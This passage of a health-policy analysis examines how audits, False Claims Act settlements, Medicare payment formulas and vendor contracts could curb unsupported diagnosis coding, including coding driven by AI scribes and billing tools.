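### Would the same audits deter unsupported codes?

Hospitals responded to the audits even though auditors imposed no fine on top of repayment. In the earlier model, repayment alone makes unsupported coding unprofitable only if detection is certain. Admissions are different because the hospital has already spent money on the patient's care. Suppose a short stay pays $6,000 and costs the hospital $4,500. A one-in-four chance of losing the whole payment reduces the expected profit from $1,500 to zero. Adding an unsupported major complication to a pneumonia stay brings in about $5,000 and might cost $50 in staff time and software, so the chance of losing that money would have to be 99 percent to have the same effect.

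Actual audit rates were well below one in four, so hospitals seem to have reacted to more than the expected repayment. They may have wanted to avoid the paperwork, or feared that an auditor would refer them for fraud. Either concern could also restrain coding.

Shi's *Appendix to Monitoring for Waste* (2023) reports that hospitals with more audits listed fewer diagnoses per claim, although the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. Shi interprets this as less upcoding, but a count doesn't show whether the missing diagnoses were false. Medicare also raised the maximum number of diagnoses on a claim from 9 to 25 in 2010, just before the audits expanded. This could bias the result if hospitals on opposite sides of a border responded to the change differently.

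The result agrees with the earlier finding that electronic health records raised Medicare billing less where recovery auditors were active. Together, the studies make it likely that audits restrain coding to some extent. They can't show how well audits would restrain coding done with AI tools, because a hospital can respond to audits by buying software that either removes unsupported codes or writes notes an auditor will accept.

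### Paying auditors a share of what they recover

The recovery auditors earned between 9 and 12.5 percent of the payments they reclaimed, after appeals. At 10 percent, an auditor earns $600 for rejecting a $6,000 stay, about $500 for removing a major complication from a pneumonia stay, and about $5 for lowering an office visit by one level. The auditor has to read a record in each case, so auditors paid this way have almost no financial reason to check office visits, where clinicians use AI scribes. Only about 5 percent of the hospital audits reclaimed part of a payment, which is the usual result when an auditor corrects a code.

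As in WISeR, the fee doesn't reward deterrence, which produced most of the savings. An auditor whose denial is overturned on appeal loses only the fee and the time spent, so a doubtful denial can be worth making. Still, 57 percent of the auditors' manual reviews in 2011 found no error, while 37 percent found an overpayment and 6 percent found an underpayment.

Hospitals appealed many of the denials. Appeals that reached an administrative law judge rose by 500 percent between 2011 and 2013, and the backlog stood at 800,000 by mid-2014. According to Shi, some of these appeals were part of a coordinated campaign to overwhelm the system. Under the 68 percent offer, hospitals dropped almost 350,000 appeals in exchange for $1.5 billion, or about $4,300 per appeal. Medicare had already paid the auditors their fees on that money. The settlement doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, because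 no judge decided those cases.

Medicare paused most of the audits in 2014 and resumed them in late 2015 with much tighter limits. The program had saved far more than it cost, but hospitals could make it unworkable by appealing. AI tools that draft appeals would make appealing cheaper.

### What the False Claims Act adds

The False Claims Act lets the US government sue anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. A court can award three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

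In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the grocery and pharmacy company SuperValu, that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on how a reasonable person might have read the rule. If a hospital's managers believed that a coding tool's suggestions broke the rules, finding a more generous interpretation later would not help them.

The Act also covers money that an institution received by mistake and then kept. Federal law gives providers and insurers 60 days to report and return an overpayment after they identify it. Suppose a hospital installs a coding tool in good faith, and six months later its staff check 100 of the tool's kidney injury codes and find 40 unsupported. The hospital has to return the money for those 40. It also has good reason to suspect the codes it did not check, and it takes a serious legal risk if it ignores them and leaves the tool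 as it is.

Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered. This matters for medical coding because outsiders seldom see the internal warnings that show what an institution knew.

### Diagnoses added after the visit

The largest settlement of this kind came in January 2026, when affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million. In *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Department of Justice alleges that from 2009 to 2018 Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not submitted to Medicare. Kaiser then allegedly sent doctors queries urging them to add these diagnoses to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year afterward. Many of the diagnoses allegedly had nothing to do with the visit.

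The government also alleged that Kaiser set targets for added diagnoses, tied bonuses to them, and ignored warnings from its own doctors and compliance auditors. Kaiser did not admit liability, and no court found it liable, according to Bloomberg's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026). The two former employees who brought the case to the government will share $95 million.

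Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, owned DxID, which reviewed medical charts for Independent Health's plans and for other insurers. The government accused them of billing for conditions that were exaggerated or didn't exist. In December 2024 they settled for up to $98 million, and DxID's founder, Betsy Gaffney, agreed to pay another $2 million. None of them admitted wrongdoing, according to KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay*.

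Independent Health may pay much less than $98 million. The Department of Justice based the settlement on what the insurer could afford, so only $34.5 million is guaranteed. The insurer also agreed to five years of oversight, in which an outside organization reviews a sample of its members' records each year. This oversight may change its coding more than the payment does. When the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reviewed Kaiser's settlement, no such agreement had been announced for Kaiser.

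Villages Health, a medical group in a Florida retirement community, settled for $541.5 million in August 2026. Insurers paid the group a percentage of what they received from Medicare, so it gained directly from higher risk scores. Sidley's *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* describes "sprints" in which employees allegedly added specific diagnoses to old records without any request from the clinician who had seen the patient. Unlike Kaiser, the group had itself reported invalid codes to the government, in late 2024. It filed for bankruptcy in 2025, so the government may not collect the full amount. The three insurers involved are also returning overpayments.

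### The case against UnitedHealth

The main legal test of add-only review is a lawsuit that a former UnitedHealth finance director filed in 2011 and the government joined in 2017. UnitedHealth paid coders to read members' charts and submitted diagnoses they found that doctors had left off their claims. The coders couldn't see which codes the doctors had submitted. If a doctor's code was missing from the coder's list, UnitedHealth did not delete the code. The government argued that each such code was a sign of an overpayment and that UnitedHealth had chosen to ignore it.

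In March 2025 Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge handling parts of the case as the court's special master, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth. According to her *Special Master's Report and Recommendation Regarding Motion for Summary Judgment* (Segal, 2025), the government had listed almost 28 million codes. The government's expert linked about 2 million of them to $2.1 billion in overpayments, but nobody had compared the codes with the charts. A coder can miss a real diagnosis because a page is missing, the handwriting is bad or there isn't enough time. Medicare's own auditors had checked about 6,500 of the listed codes and found support for 89 percent.

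That result refutes the government's assumption that all the codes were false, but it also means that 11 percent lacked support. If the same share of the $2.1 billion was unsupported, UnitedHealth received about $230 million too much. This figure is rough because the audited codes may not be typical. The government could have made a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of 400 codes, which would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at an error rate near 11 percent. UnitedHealth had offered to hand over the roughly 21 million charts, but the government declined. Segal found that nothing had prevented the government from reviewing a sample.

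Segal also concluded that the government had no evidence of "knowing and improper" avoidance. On this reading, the Act requires the government to show conduct that deceived it, not merely that an insurer kept an overpayment. The government argues that an insurer breaks the law if it deliberately ignores what its own reviews reveal. Earlier decisions could support either view. A federal appeals court said in 2016 that one-sided reviews can make an insurer's certification of its data false, but don't always. In January 2014, CMS proposed requiring chart reviews to look for errors in both directions, but it dropped the proposal that May.

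Segal's report is a recommendation to the judge, and the government has objected to it. The government says UnitedHealth used its coders to find codes that paid more and collected $7.2 billion as a result, according to Recamara's *US DOJ asks court to reject report*. The latest entry in Law360's list of its coverage of the case, *United States of America v. United Health Group, Inc. et al*, is from May 2025, when UnitedHealth urged the court not to review Segal's conclusions.

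### Who knows when software proposes the code?

When a coding tool suggests a diagnosis and a doctor clicks "accept", it may be hard to find anyone who knew the code was false. The doctor may have trusted the tool, the hospital may have trusted the doctor, and the vendor may never have seen the chart. But in the Kaiser case, the government pointed to targets, bonuses and ignored warnings, which concern what the organization knew, so its allegations did not depend on a single doctor's state of mind.

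AI tools can leave similar evidence. Suppose a hospital's logs show that doctors accept 98 percent of suggestions within a few seconds, and its compliance office reports that a third of the accepted codes fail clinical validation. If the hospital does nothing, the government could argue that it acted recklessly. A doctor who accepts hundreds of suggestions without reading them also has a weaker claim to an honest mistake than one who reads a suggestion and wrongly believes it is correct.

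Segal's reasoning could also discourage institutions from checking for overpayments. UnitedHealth's coders worked without seeing the doctors' codes, which made it harder to prove that the company knew any particular code was wrong. An insurer whose software compares its findings with the submitted codes would have a list of probable overpayments, which it would have to investigate or risk a lawsuit. An insurer that cares only about money may prefer software that never makes the comparison. The law discourages that choice only if courts treat it as deliberate ignorance.

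A vendor can be liable without submitting any bills, because the Act covers those who cause false claims. In June 2026, the companies Matrix and HealthFair and HealthFair's founder agreed to pay $56.5 million over allegations that they had caused false or invalid diagnosis codes to be submitted, according to the Department of Justice. DxID, which sold chart reviews to insurers, is another close parallel.

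The case against an AI vendor would be strongest if the vendor set a threshold at which it knew most suggestions were wrong, or kept selling the tool unchanged after customers reported false codes. A fee based on added revenue would give it a motive. The vendor would have a better defense if it had disclosed the error rates and the hospital had then loosened the settings. A contract that leaves the final decision to the clinician might help the vendor, but it wouldn't change what the vendor knew. Doctors also made the final decisions in the Practice Fusion case, but the crime there was a kickback.

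The recent settlements don't answer these questions. In its announcement, the Justice Department describes Kaiser's "various mechanisms to mine" patients' histories but doesn't mention AI, and Sidley attributes the edits at Villages Health to employees.

### Are the penalties large and likely enough?

With triple damages, an institution that considers only money would stop adding unsupported codes once the chance of paying those damages exceeded one in three. The true chance is almost certainly much lower. Kaiser, Villages Health, Matrix and HealthFair settled for a total of about $1.15 billion in 2026, and a smaller provider, Complete Health, agreed to pay $14.1 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000*. CMS's error estimates suggest that Medicare overpaid private plans by about $21.4 billion in 2023 alone. The settlements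 equal about 5 cents per dollar of that one year's overpayments, though they cover many years of billing. Many of the overpayments were probably honest mistakes, which the Act doesn't punish, but even a rate several times higher would be too low to deter an institution that considers only money.

Settlements can still deter more spending than they recover. Shi cites a study by Jetson Leder-Luis, which found that whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare fraud prevented about $7 of spending for every dollar recovered. It is unclear whether the same ratio applies to diagnosis codes. None of the settlements above came with data on how the institution's coding changed afterward.

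Medicare Advantage audits are also too rare for us to expect the response that Shi found. The recovery auditors reviewed 4 percent of hospital admissions at their peak, while a full round of Medicare Advantage audits would cover about 0.1 percent of members.

Enforcement is probably most effective against diagnoses that staff add long after a visit, because the edits are dated and the employees who made them can testify. It is much weaker against a false diagnosis that a scribe writes into the original note. Delay weakens it further. The Kaiser settlement came more than seven years after the alleged conduct ended, and a hospital would replace its AI tool several times in that period.

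## Which payment and contract rules remove the reward for extra codes?

Audits and lawsuits make it riskier to bill an unsupported code. A payer can also make such a code less profitable by lowering R, the extra payment that a code brings. This works even when nobody can tell which codes are false, but it lowers the payment for real illness too.

### The same cut for everybody

The simplest remedy is a flat cut, such as the 5.9 percent CMS takes off every Medicare Advantage plan's risk scores. The cut began at 3.41 percent in 2010, according to a letter to CMS from MedPAC (2026). Congress set a minimum of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose to 5.9 percent by 2018. CMS may cut more than the minimum, but MedPAC points out that it never has.

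Suppose two plans have the same number of members, all equally ill, and the right payment is $12,000 per member. After a 5.9 percent cut, a plan receives that amount only if its coding makes its members look 6.3 percent sicker than traditional Medicare's coding would. If the two plans code differently, at least one is paid the wrong amount.

| Payment per member | Plan that codes 2% high | Plan that codes 20% high |
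|---|---|---|
| No cut | $12,240 | $14,400 |
| 5.9% cut | $11,518 | $13,550 |
| 9.9% cut | $11,027 | $12,973 |

Under the current cut, Medicare underpays the first plan by $482 per member and still overpays the second by $1,550. With a 9.9 percent cut, Medicare would spend the correct total on the two plans, but it would underpay one by as much as it overpaid the other.

A flat cut also barely reduces the reward for adding another code. The code for Mr. Smith's morbid obesity brings his plan $1,968 a year with the cut, compared with $2,092 without it.

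Several organizations asked for larger cuts for the plans that code most, according to CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). Some argued that the flat cut benefits large insurers at the expense of small ones. MedPAC's data partly support this, since eight of the ten largest organizations coded at least 5 percentage points above the level the cut offsets. CMS replied that applying the minimum cut uniformly was sufficient for 2027.

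Tiered cuts would be fairer on average, but they would create thresholds that plans could game. Suppose CMS cut risk scores by 5 percent for plans whose coding inflates them by less than 10 percent, and by 10 percent for all other plans. A plan at 9.9 percent would lose about 5 percent of its revenue by crossing the threshold, and would have to reach 16 percent to get that money back. Plans would stop just short of the threshold or go far past it. CMS would also have to estimate each plan's coding separately, and it could mistake a plan's unusually sick members for inflated coding.

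A few commenters wanted CMS to apply the cut only to the part of the score that comes from diagnoses. The current cut also lowers payments for members with no coded illness. If all of a plan's members were like Mr. Smith before the chart review, a cut of about 9.6 percent on diagnoses alone would save as much as the current cut and reduce the reward for each new diagnosis a little more. CMS replied that the law requires it to adjust the risk score, which combines both parts.

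### How Medicare cut hospital rates after 2008

Medicare used flat cuts for hospitals too. In fiscal year 2008 it introduced the DRG severity tiers it uses today, and CMS expected hospitals to document more illness in response. Congress limited the advance cuts meant to offset this to 0.6 percent in 2008 and 0.9 percent in 2009, but told CMS to recover any excess payments later. CMS estimated that documentation and coding had raised payments by 5.4 percent by 2009. In January 2013 Congress ordered CMS to recover a further $11 billion between 2014 and 2017.

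CMS sorted the same claims under both the old and the new DRGs to separate the effects of coding and illness. Sicker patients should raise average severity under both systems, so CMS attributed the additional rise under the new one to coding. Hospitals objected that some of that rise came from real illness. CMS would also count most of the increase from an AI coding tool as illness, because a tool that adds diagnoses while the DRG rules stay the same would raise severity under both systems.

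These cuts recovered money from hospitals as a group, so each hospital had little reason to limit its own coding. If a hospital that receives 0.03 percent of Medicare's inpatient payments gains $1 million by adding codes, and Medicare later recovers the full amount through a national cut, the hospital's share of that cut is $300. Hospitals that had not changed their coding also paid.

The AHA fact sheet attributes part of the current rise in coding intensity to providers adapting to new coding guidelines. If that is right, the rise should level off, and a payment cut based on continued growth would be too large. CMS could avoid this by remeasuring coding intensity each year before changing the cut.

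### Paying less for the codes that plans inflate most

V28, the newer Medicare Advantage risk formula, lowers the payment for diagnoses that private plans report unusually often. CMS phased it in from 2024 to 2026.

Suppose 10 percent of people in traditional Medicare have a certain diagnosis and cost $1,000 more than average. If the payment formula includes the diagnosis, a plan gets an extra $1,000 for each member coded with it. A plan that searches hard and codes it for 20 percent of members gets an average of $200 per member, compared with $100 if it coded at traditional Medicare's rate. If CMS drops the diagnosis from the formula, other factors such as age and sex absorb its cost, and every plan gets about $100 per member. That payment is right if the plan's members are no sicker than average. But if 20 percent of them really do cost $1,000 more, the plan loses $100 per member.

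MedPAC credits V28 with reducing coding intensity by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. In its February letter, it estimates the full difference between the old and new formulas at 8.8 points for 2024, or about 2.9 for each third of the phase-in. This is good evidence of the immediate effect because it comes from applying both formulas to the same year. It is weaker evidence of the effect after insurers direct their software toward the diagnoses that still raise payments.

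KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) reports that some insurers blamed V28 when they cut back their plans. Such cuts can hurt members. The medical group association AMGA says 1.8 million people were in plans in 2024 that were no longer available in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS gives Medicare Advantage rates a 2.48% bump for 2027 plan year*. Yet the average rebate, which pays for extra benefits, reached a record $222 per member per month in 2026, after V28 was fully phased in. MedPAC says this happened because insurers adjusted their bids.

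CMS had planned to go further in 2027 by updating V28, which uses data from 2018 and 2019, with diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. Industry groups opposed the update and ran a campaign that sent CMS thousands of identical letters. In April CMS dropped the update for 2027, saying insurers needed more time to adjust to V28. KFF estimates the resulting increase in payments per member at nearly 5 percent, or $26 billion in total, half of it from rising risk scores.

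The update did have a flaw, because the 2024 data would have made wounds look too expensive and other conditions too cheap. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which are coverings for wounds, rose from about $1 billion in 2021 to over $10 billion in 2024, and CMS expects it to fall sharply after a change in prices. MedPAC suggested correcting the 2024 data for the new prices, which would have dealt with the flaw without keeping data from before the pandemic.

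The formula also partly offsets score increases caused by AI. CMS divides every score by a normalization factor that rises with the average score in traditional Medicare, and it raised the factor from 1.067 for 2026 to 1.079 for 2027. If AI scribes led doctors in both programs to record 3 percent more illness, a higher factor would eventually cancel the gain for private plans. But CMS would then pay a plan whose doctors did not use scribes about 3 percent less for the same patients, which would give the plan a reason to buy scribes.

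### The 2027 decision on chart reviews

Medicare can also refuse to pay for diagnoses from sources that insurers control. For 2027, CMS will exclude diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer has not tied to a record of a particular visit. It made an exception for members who switch insurers. It will also exclude diagnoses from audio-only visits.

CMS requires every diagnosis that counts toward payment to come from a face-to-face visit, and it can't check this without knowing which visit produced the diagnosis. MedPAC notes that CMS and the health department's inspector general have both found members whose new diagnosis came from a chart review that wasn't linked to a visit, and who had no record of a visit where the diagnosis could have been made.

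Patil and Schmidt of Georgetown University estimate that the exclusion will lower payments by 1.53 percent, compared with about 1.78 percent without the exception. A 1.53 percent cut would be about $9 billion of the $615 billion that MedPAC projects for 2026. Chart reviews alone brought in about $24 billion in 2023, though under a formula that paid more for many diagnoses.

Insurers can avoid some of the loss by linking the same diagnoses to visits, as one commenter warned CMS. If Mr. Smith's doctor recorded his weight and height at a visit in March and noted that he was morbidly obese, his plan can link the diagnosis to that visit and keep the $1,968. AI makes this matching easy. If the visit supports the diagnosis, the rule has worked as CMS intended, because the agency says its purpose is data integrity rather than any particular effect on risk scores. But insurers also have more reason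 to use alerts or an AI scribe to get diagnoses into the note during the visit, because those diagnoses are already linked to it.

The exception for people who switch insurers is sensible, because a new insurer may have a member's old charts but no claims for the visits they describe. But it also leaves room for gaming, since it gives insurers a reason to concentrate unlinked reviews on people who have just joined.

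AMGA objects that the new policy could exclude valid diagnoses for people with chronic conditions. That will happen in some cases, such as when an insurer has a genuine record but can't match it to a visit. The error would matter less to patients than to the insurer, because patients can still get treatment for a condition that doesn't count toward the risk score.

The 2027 rules do not exclude diagnoses from health risk assessments, which brought in about $15 billion in 2023. CMS could refuse to pay for a diagnosis that appears in an assessment but in no other record that year. Insurers could respond by arranging short follow-up visits to repeat the diagnosis. These visits would cost more than a questionnaire and would help some patients, but a visit that only repeats a code would add to spending without improving care.

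### Evidence that the paid party does not control

A payer could also estimate illness from data that are harder to inflate, such as prescriptions and laboratory results. Researchers already use these data to help detect heavy coding. Meyers and colleagues used prescriptions this way in their study of corporate practices.

Once these data determined payment, plans would have a reason to optimize them too. If a drug that costs $50 a year raised a plan's payment by $1,500, the plan would have a reason to encourage doctors to prescribe it to people with borderline disease. Like a false diagnosis code, an unnecessary drug wastes money, but it can also harm the patient. A payer could require several months of prescriptions before it counts the condition, which would make this practice more expensive but would not stop it.

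Laboratory results are harder to fake, but institutions decide how often to test. If a healthy patient has a 5 percent chance of an abnormal result on any one test, the chance of at least one abnormal result in ten independent tests is about 40 percent. A rule that counts the worst result would therefore reward repeated testing. A payer could use the average instead, or require two abnormal results several months apart.

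Medicare already bases some payments partly on a survey. PACE, a program for frail older people who would otherwise need nursing home care, receives extra money that depends partly on members' answers about daily activities such as bathing and dressing. PACE organizations complained to CMS that few members respond, especially those with dementia, and that the survey therefore misses some of the frailest. Several asked CMS to let their staff offer help with the form without waiting for members to request it. CMS refused because differences in how organizations gave the survey could distort their scores.

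People with dementia need help with surveys, but a PACE organization earns more when its members report more limitations. An independent interviewer could solve most of this problem, at a higher cost per survey.

### Tying severity to treatment

Hospitals would gain less from extra codes if Medicare paid for a complication only when the patient received treatment for it. DRGs already depend partly on procedures. A stricter rule might count acute respiratory failure as an MCC only if the patient needed a certain level of breathing support.

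Paying for a diagnosis only if it was treated would stop payment for many of the mild or false diagnoses that have no effect on care, but it would also give hospitals a reason to treat more. If only a blood transfusion qualified anemia as a complication or comorbidity (CC), and the CC added $1,290, a hospital could profit from giving blood to patients who would do well on iron. Accepting several treatments, including cheap ones, would be safer, but then almost any treatment order would qualify. A payer can reduce the danger by choosing treatments that doctors would be very reluctant to give without a medical reason.

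A simpler option is to narrow the price difference between tiers. In the earlier model, with k at $10, a 5 percent chance of detection and a $3,000 cost for a caught code, a hospital adds 85 unsupported codes when each pays $1,000 and 35 when each pays $500. Halving the payment removes more than half of the codes because the expected penalty stays at $150 per code. But hospitals with many severely ill patients would lose money on those patients and might try to send them elsewhere.

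### Capping growth in risk scores

A cap limits how much a plan's average risk score can rise in a year. With a 3 percent cap, a plan whose new AI tool raises its score by 5 percent gains nothing from the last 2 points. The Medicare Shared Savings Program, in which groups of doctors and hospitals share in savings on traditional Medicare patients, already uses such a cap.

Caps limit sudden jumps in coding, which an AI tool could cause, but they don't reduce coding that was already heavy. A plan that starts 20 percent above traditional Medicare keeps its advantage, while a plan that has coded lightly can't catch up quickly, even if its members have the conditions it failed to code. Plans would also have a reason to code as much as possible in the year before the cap takes effect. The cap could also underpay a plan whose members really become sicker, such as after an epidemic, unless CMS adjusts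 it for changes that affect everyone.

### Paying by time, by episode or per person

For office visits, a payer could base payment only on time, not complexity. A note about poor sleep would then not change the price of the visit in the earlier example, where a patient with knee pain also mentions sleeping badly. The payer could check the minutes against the appointment schedule and, if the practice keeps it, the scribe's recording. It could also look for implausibly long days, such as 20 visits billed at 40 minutes each, or more than 13 hours.

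Time is still a proxy. Clinicians can round up, and time spent on records before and after the visit is hard to check. Slow doctors would earn more per patient than efficient ones. A scribe that saves two minutes on each of 20 appointments should cut the day's billable time by 40 minutes, so a doctor paid by time would lose money by using it and billing honestly. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) argues more broadly that payments based on clinicians' time and activities discourage tools that reduce visits, procedures or other billable work.

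Payment by episode sets one price for a whole course of care, such as a pregnancy and delivery. With a single price, the anemia code would have brought maternity hospitals no extra money. But it would underpay hospitals that care for many high-risk mothers. If the payer adjusts the price for risk to protect those hospitals, extra diagnosis codes bring in more money again. Providers can also still earn more by starting more episodes, which matters more for knee surgery than for childbirth.

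Per-person payment removes the reward for extra visits, extra tests and higher visit levels. But the payer then has to adjust payments for illness to protect those who take sick patients, which rewards diagnosis codes that raise the risk score. Medicare Advantage works this way, as did the insurers' contracts with Villages Health. As further examples of insurers' coding, AHA cites one insurer's March 2026 settlement with the Justice Department and a lawsuit that Massachusetts filed against another in May.

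### Testing rules on simulated hospitals

Before a payer changes a rule, it would benefit from knowing how hospitals will respond. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, a May 2026 paper, describes Medi-Sim, a simulator built to estimate those responses.

In Medi-Sim, a hospital administrator sets the rules, including how much weight care teams give to profit and to quality. The teams can respond by changing the codes, choosing easier patients, delaying care, changing how much effort they put in, or changing who gets scarce resources such as beds. They follow fixed formulas and are not AI agents. Each patient has a true complexity, which determines the care needed, and a coded complexity, which determines the payment. The coder gives each possible code a score:

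score = weight on profit × added revenue − chance of audit × penalty − ethical cost of exaggerating

The terms correspond to R, pF and m in the earlier model. The coder tends to choose the code with the highest score.

In one experiment, researchers raised the audit probability from zero to 50 percent. In hospitals that gave equal weight to profit and quality, upcoding fell from 63.6 to 0.1 percent, but selection of patients with simple cases more than doubled. The teams still had a reason to increase profit, and selecting these patients was another way to do it. Real audits could have the same side effect, so an evaluation of audits should also check whether very ill patients find it harder to get care.

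Bonuses caused a different problem by making the hospital's performance score a worse guide to health. The score combined health with waiting times, rejected patients and costs. Teams with higher scores tended to produce less health even with no bonus (a correlation of −0.45), and the correlation strengthened to −0.84 with the largest bonus pool.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the rules over 200 rounds, starting from nine hand-written sets. The simulator scored each version on the hospital's funds and reputation, with deductions for upcoding, unsafe waits, rejected patients and insolvency. They also ran a separate search that optimized only for profit.

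| Rules | Upcoding | Patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, profit-seeking | 75.8% | 6.8% | 7,288 |
| Found by the search for profit alone | 80.7% | 6.8% | 7,354 |
| Best hand-written set for the mixed goal | 0% | 5.8% | 5,446 |
| Found by the search for the mixed goal | 0% | 3.3% | 5,481 |

The best hand-written set of rules had already eliminated up-coding, so the search mainly helped by reducing rejections. The abstract nevertheless describes the last row as a program that "eliminates up-coding" while keeping most of the funds. When the search started from a single neutral set of rules, it found nothing better than that set.

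More importantly, the zero came from a change to the simulated coder's behavior, not from a payment rule. The search could also edit the formulas for how staff behave, and the winning version gives the coder's formula a huge penalty whenever a code exceeds the patient's true complexity by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Medicare can't rewrite the preferences of a hospital's coders, and nobody outside a simulator knows a patient's true complexity.

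A vendor could build a similar limit into an AI coding tool by banning codes that the evidence in the chart doesn't support. But this would only work if the chart were accurate. Medi-Sim also isn't calibrated to any real hospital, so its results can help identify side effects to look for but can't predict their size.

### Rules for vendors and their tools

Contracts can remove some incentives without any change in Medicare's prices. One rule would ban vendor fees that depend on added revenue. The earlier tool adds 450 correct codes in a month, deletes 15 false ones and leaves 85 false ones on the bills. If each code is worth $1,000 and the vendor gets 5 percent of the net gain, the vendor earns $22,500 from the additions and loses $750 on the deletions. If the vendor improved the tool to delete the other 85 false codes, it would lose another $4,250.

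A flat fee removes that penalty for honest work. A fee of $10 for each confirmed correction, in either direction, would reward that work, paying the vendor $850 for catching the 85 codes. It would also encourage trivial corrections, such as swaps between codes that pay the same, so the contract would have to define which corrections earn the fee.

A ban on revenue-based fees would be cheap but would probably have little effect on AI scribes. The prices found for scribes are already flat, and clinicians still bill more after they start using one. Hospitals can choose the product that raises revenue most, whatever they pay for it. Vendors could also get around a ban by charging more at renewal to customers whose revenue had risen.

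Another rule would require any tool that proposes additional codes to also look for unsupported ones. CMS considered a similar requirement for insurers' chart reviews in 2014 and dropped it. A vendor could comply with a tool that suggests adding a code when it is 10 percent likely to be right, but suggests deleting one only when it is 99 percent likely to be wrong. The rule would therefore need to set the same standard of evidence for additions and deletions, and a buyer or payer would have to test the tool on charts with planted errors.

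Deletions also have drawbacks. Doctors would have to answer more queries, and the tool might remove a real diagnosis because the note describes it badly. Hospitals may also worry about legal consequences, since each proposed deletion is written notice of a possible overpayment. A payer could make the rule easier to accept by promising not to seek extra penalties for errors that a hospital finds and corrects promptly.

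Developers could also keep prices out of the tool, so that it can't favor a code because the code pays more. The billing office could easily undo this by sorting the suggestions by value and reviewing only the most profitable, so the rule also has to cover the order in which staff see them. No published study appears to have compared hospitals with and without such contracts, so the case for them rests on reasoning about incentives.

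### The Peterson institute's proposals

*Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, published by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in October 2026, calls for changes in evidence, coverage, payment and care delivery (Pennic, 2026, *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*). The report is mainly about clinical AI, which helps diagnose or treat patients, and argues that current payment rules favor administrative AI, such as billing tools, over clinical AI.

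*The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) quotes the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, as saying that administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them." Clinical AI often has no comparable source of income. But paying for it per use would probably raise spending substantially, because software can provide far more services than clinicians can. According to the institute, per-person payment avoids this problem but doesn't give providers enough reason to make the initial investment.

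It sees more promise in paying for outcomes, but concludes that no single payment model suits every use of AI. It says in its July report that payment for clinical AI should bring costs down and change as evidence accumulates. MedCity News' *How Should Clinical AI Be Paid For* (2026) describes one way to do this: start with high rates and lower them as use grows.

These proposals could make clinical AI a better investment relative to billing tools, but they would not by themselves reduce the reward for an extra code, because a hospital could buy both. Pearson also wants payers to find payment models that "reward adoption but not increase spending", which would require payers to change the prices that make billing tools profitable.

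Outcome payments can also be gamed. The workshop behind the July report focused on treating high blood pressure, so suppose a payer gives a clinic $200 for each patient whose blood pressure comes under control. Because blood pressure varies from day to day, some people enrolled after a single high reading will have a normal one next time without any treatment, and the clinic will still be paid. The clinic could also keep measuring difficult patients until one reading is low enough. The payer could prevent most of this by using average readings sent to it directly from a home monitor. The clinic would still earn more from mild cases, and if the payer offered more for severe ones, someone would have to decide which cases were severe.
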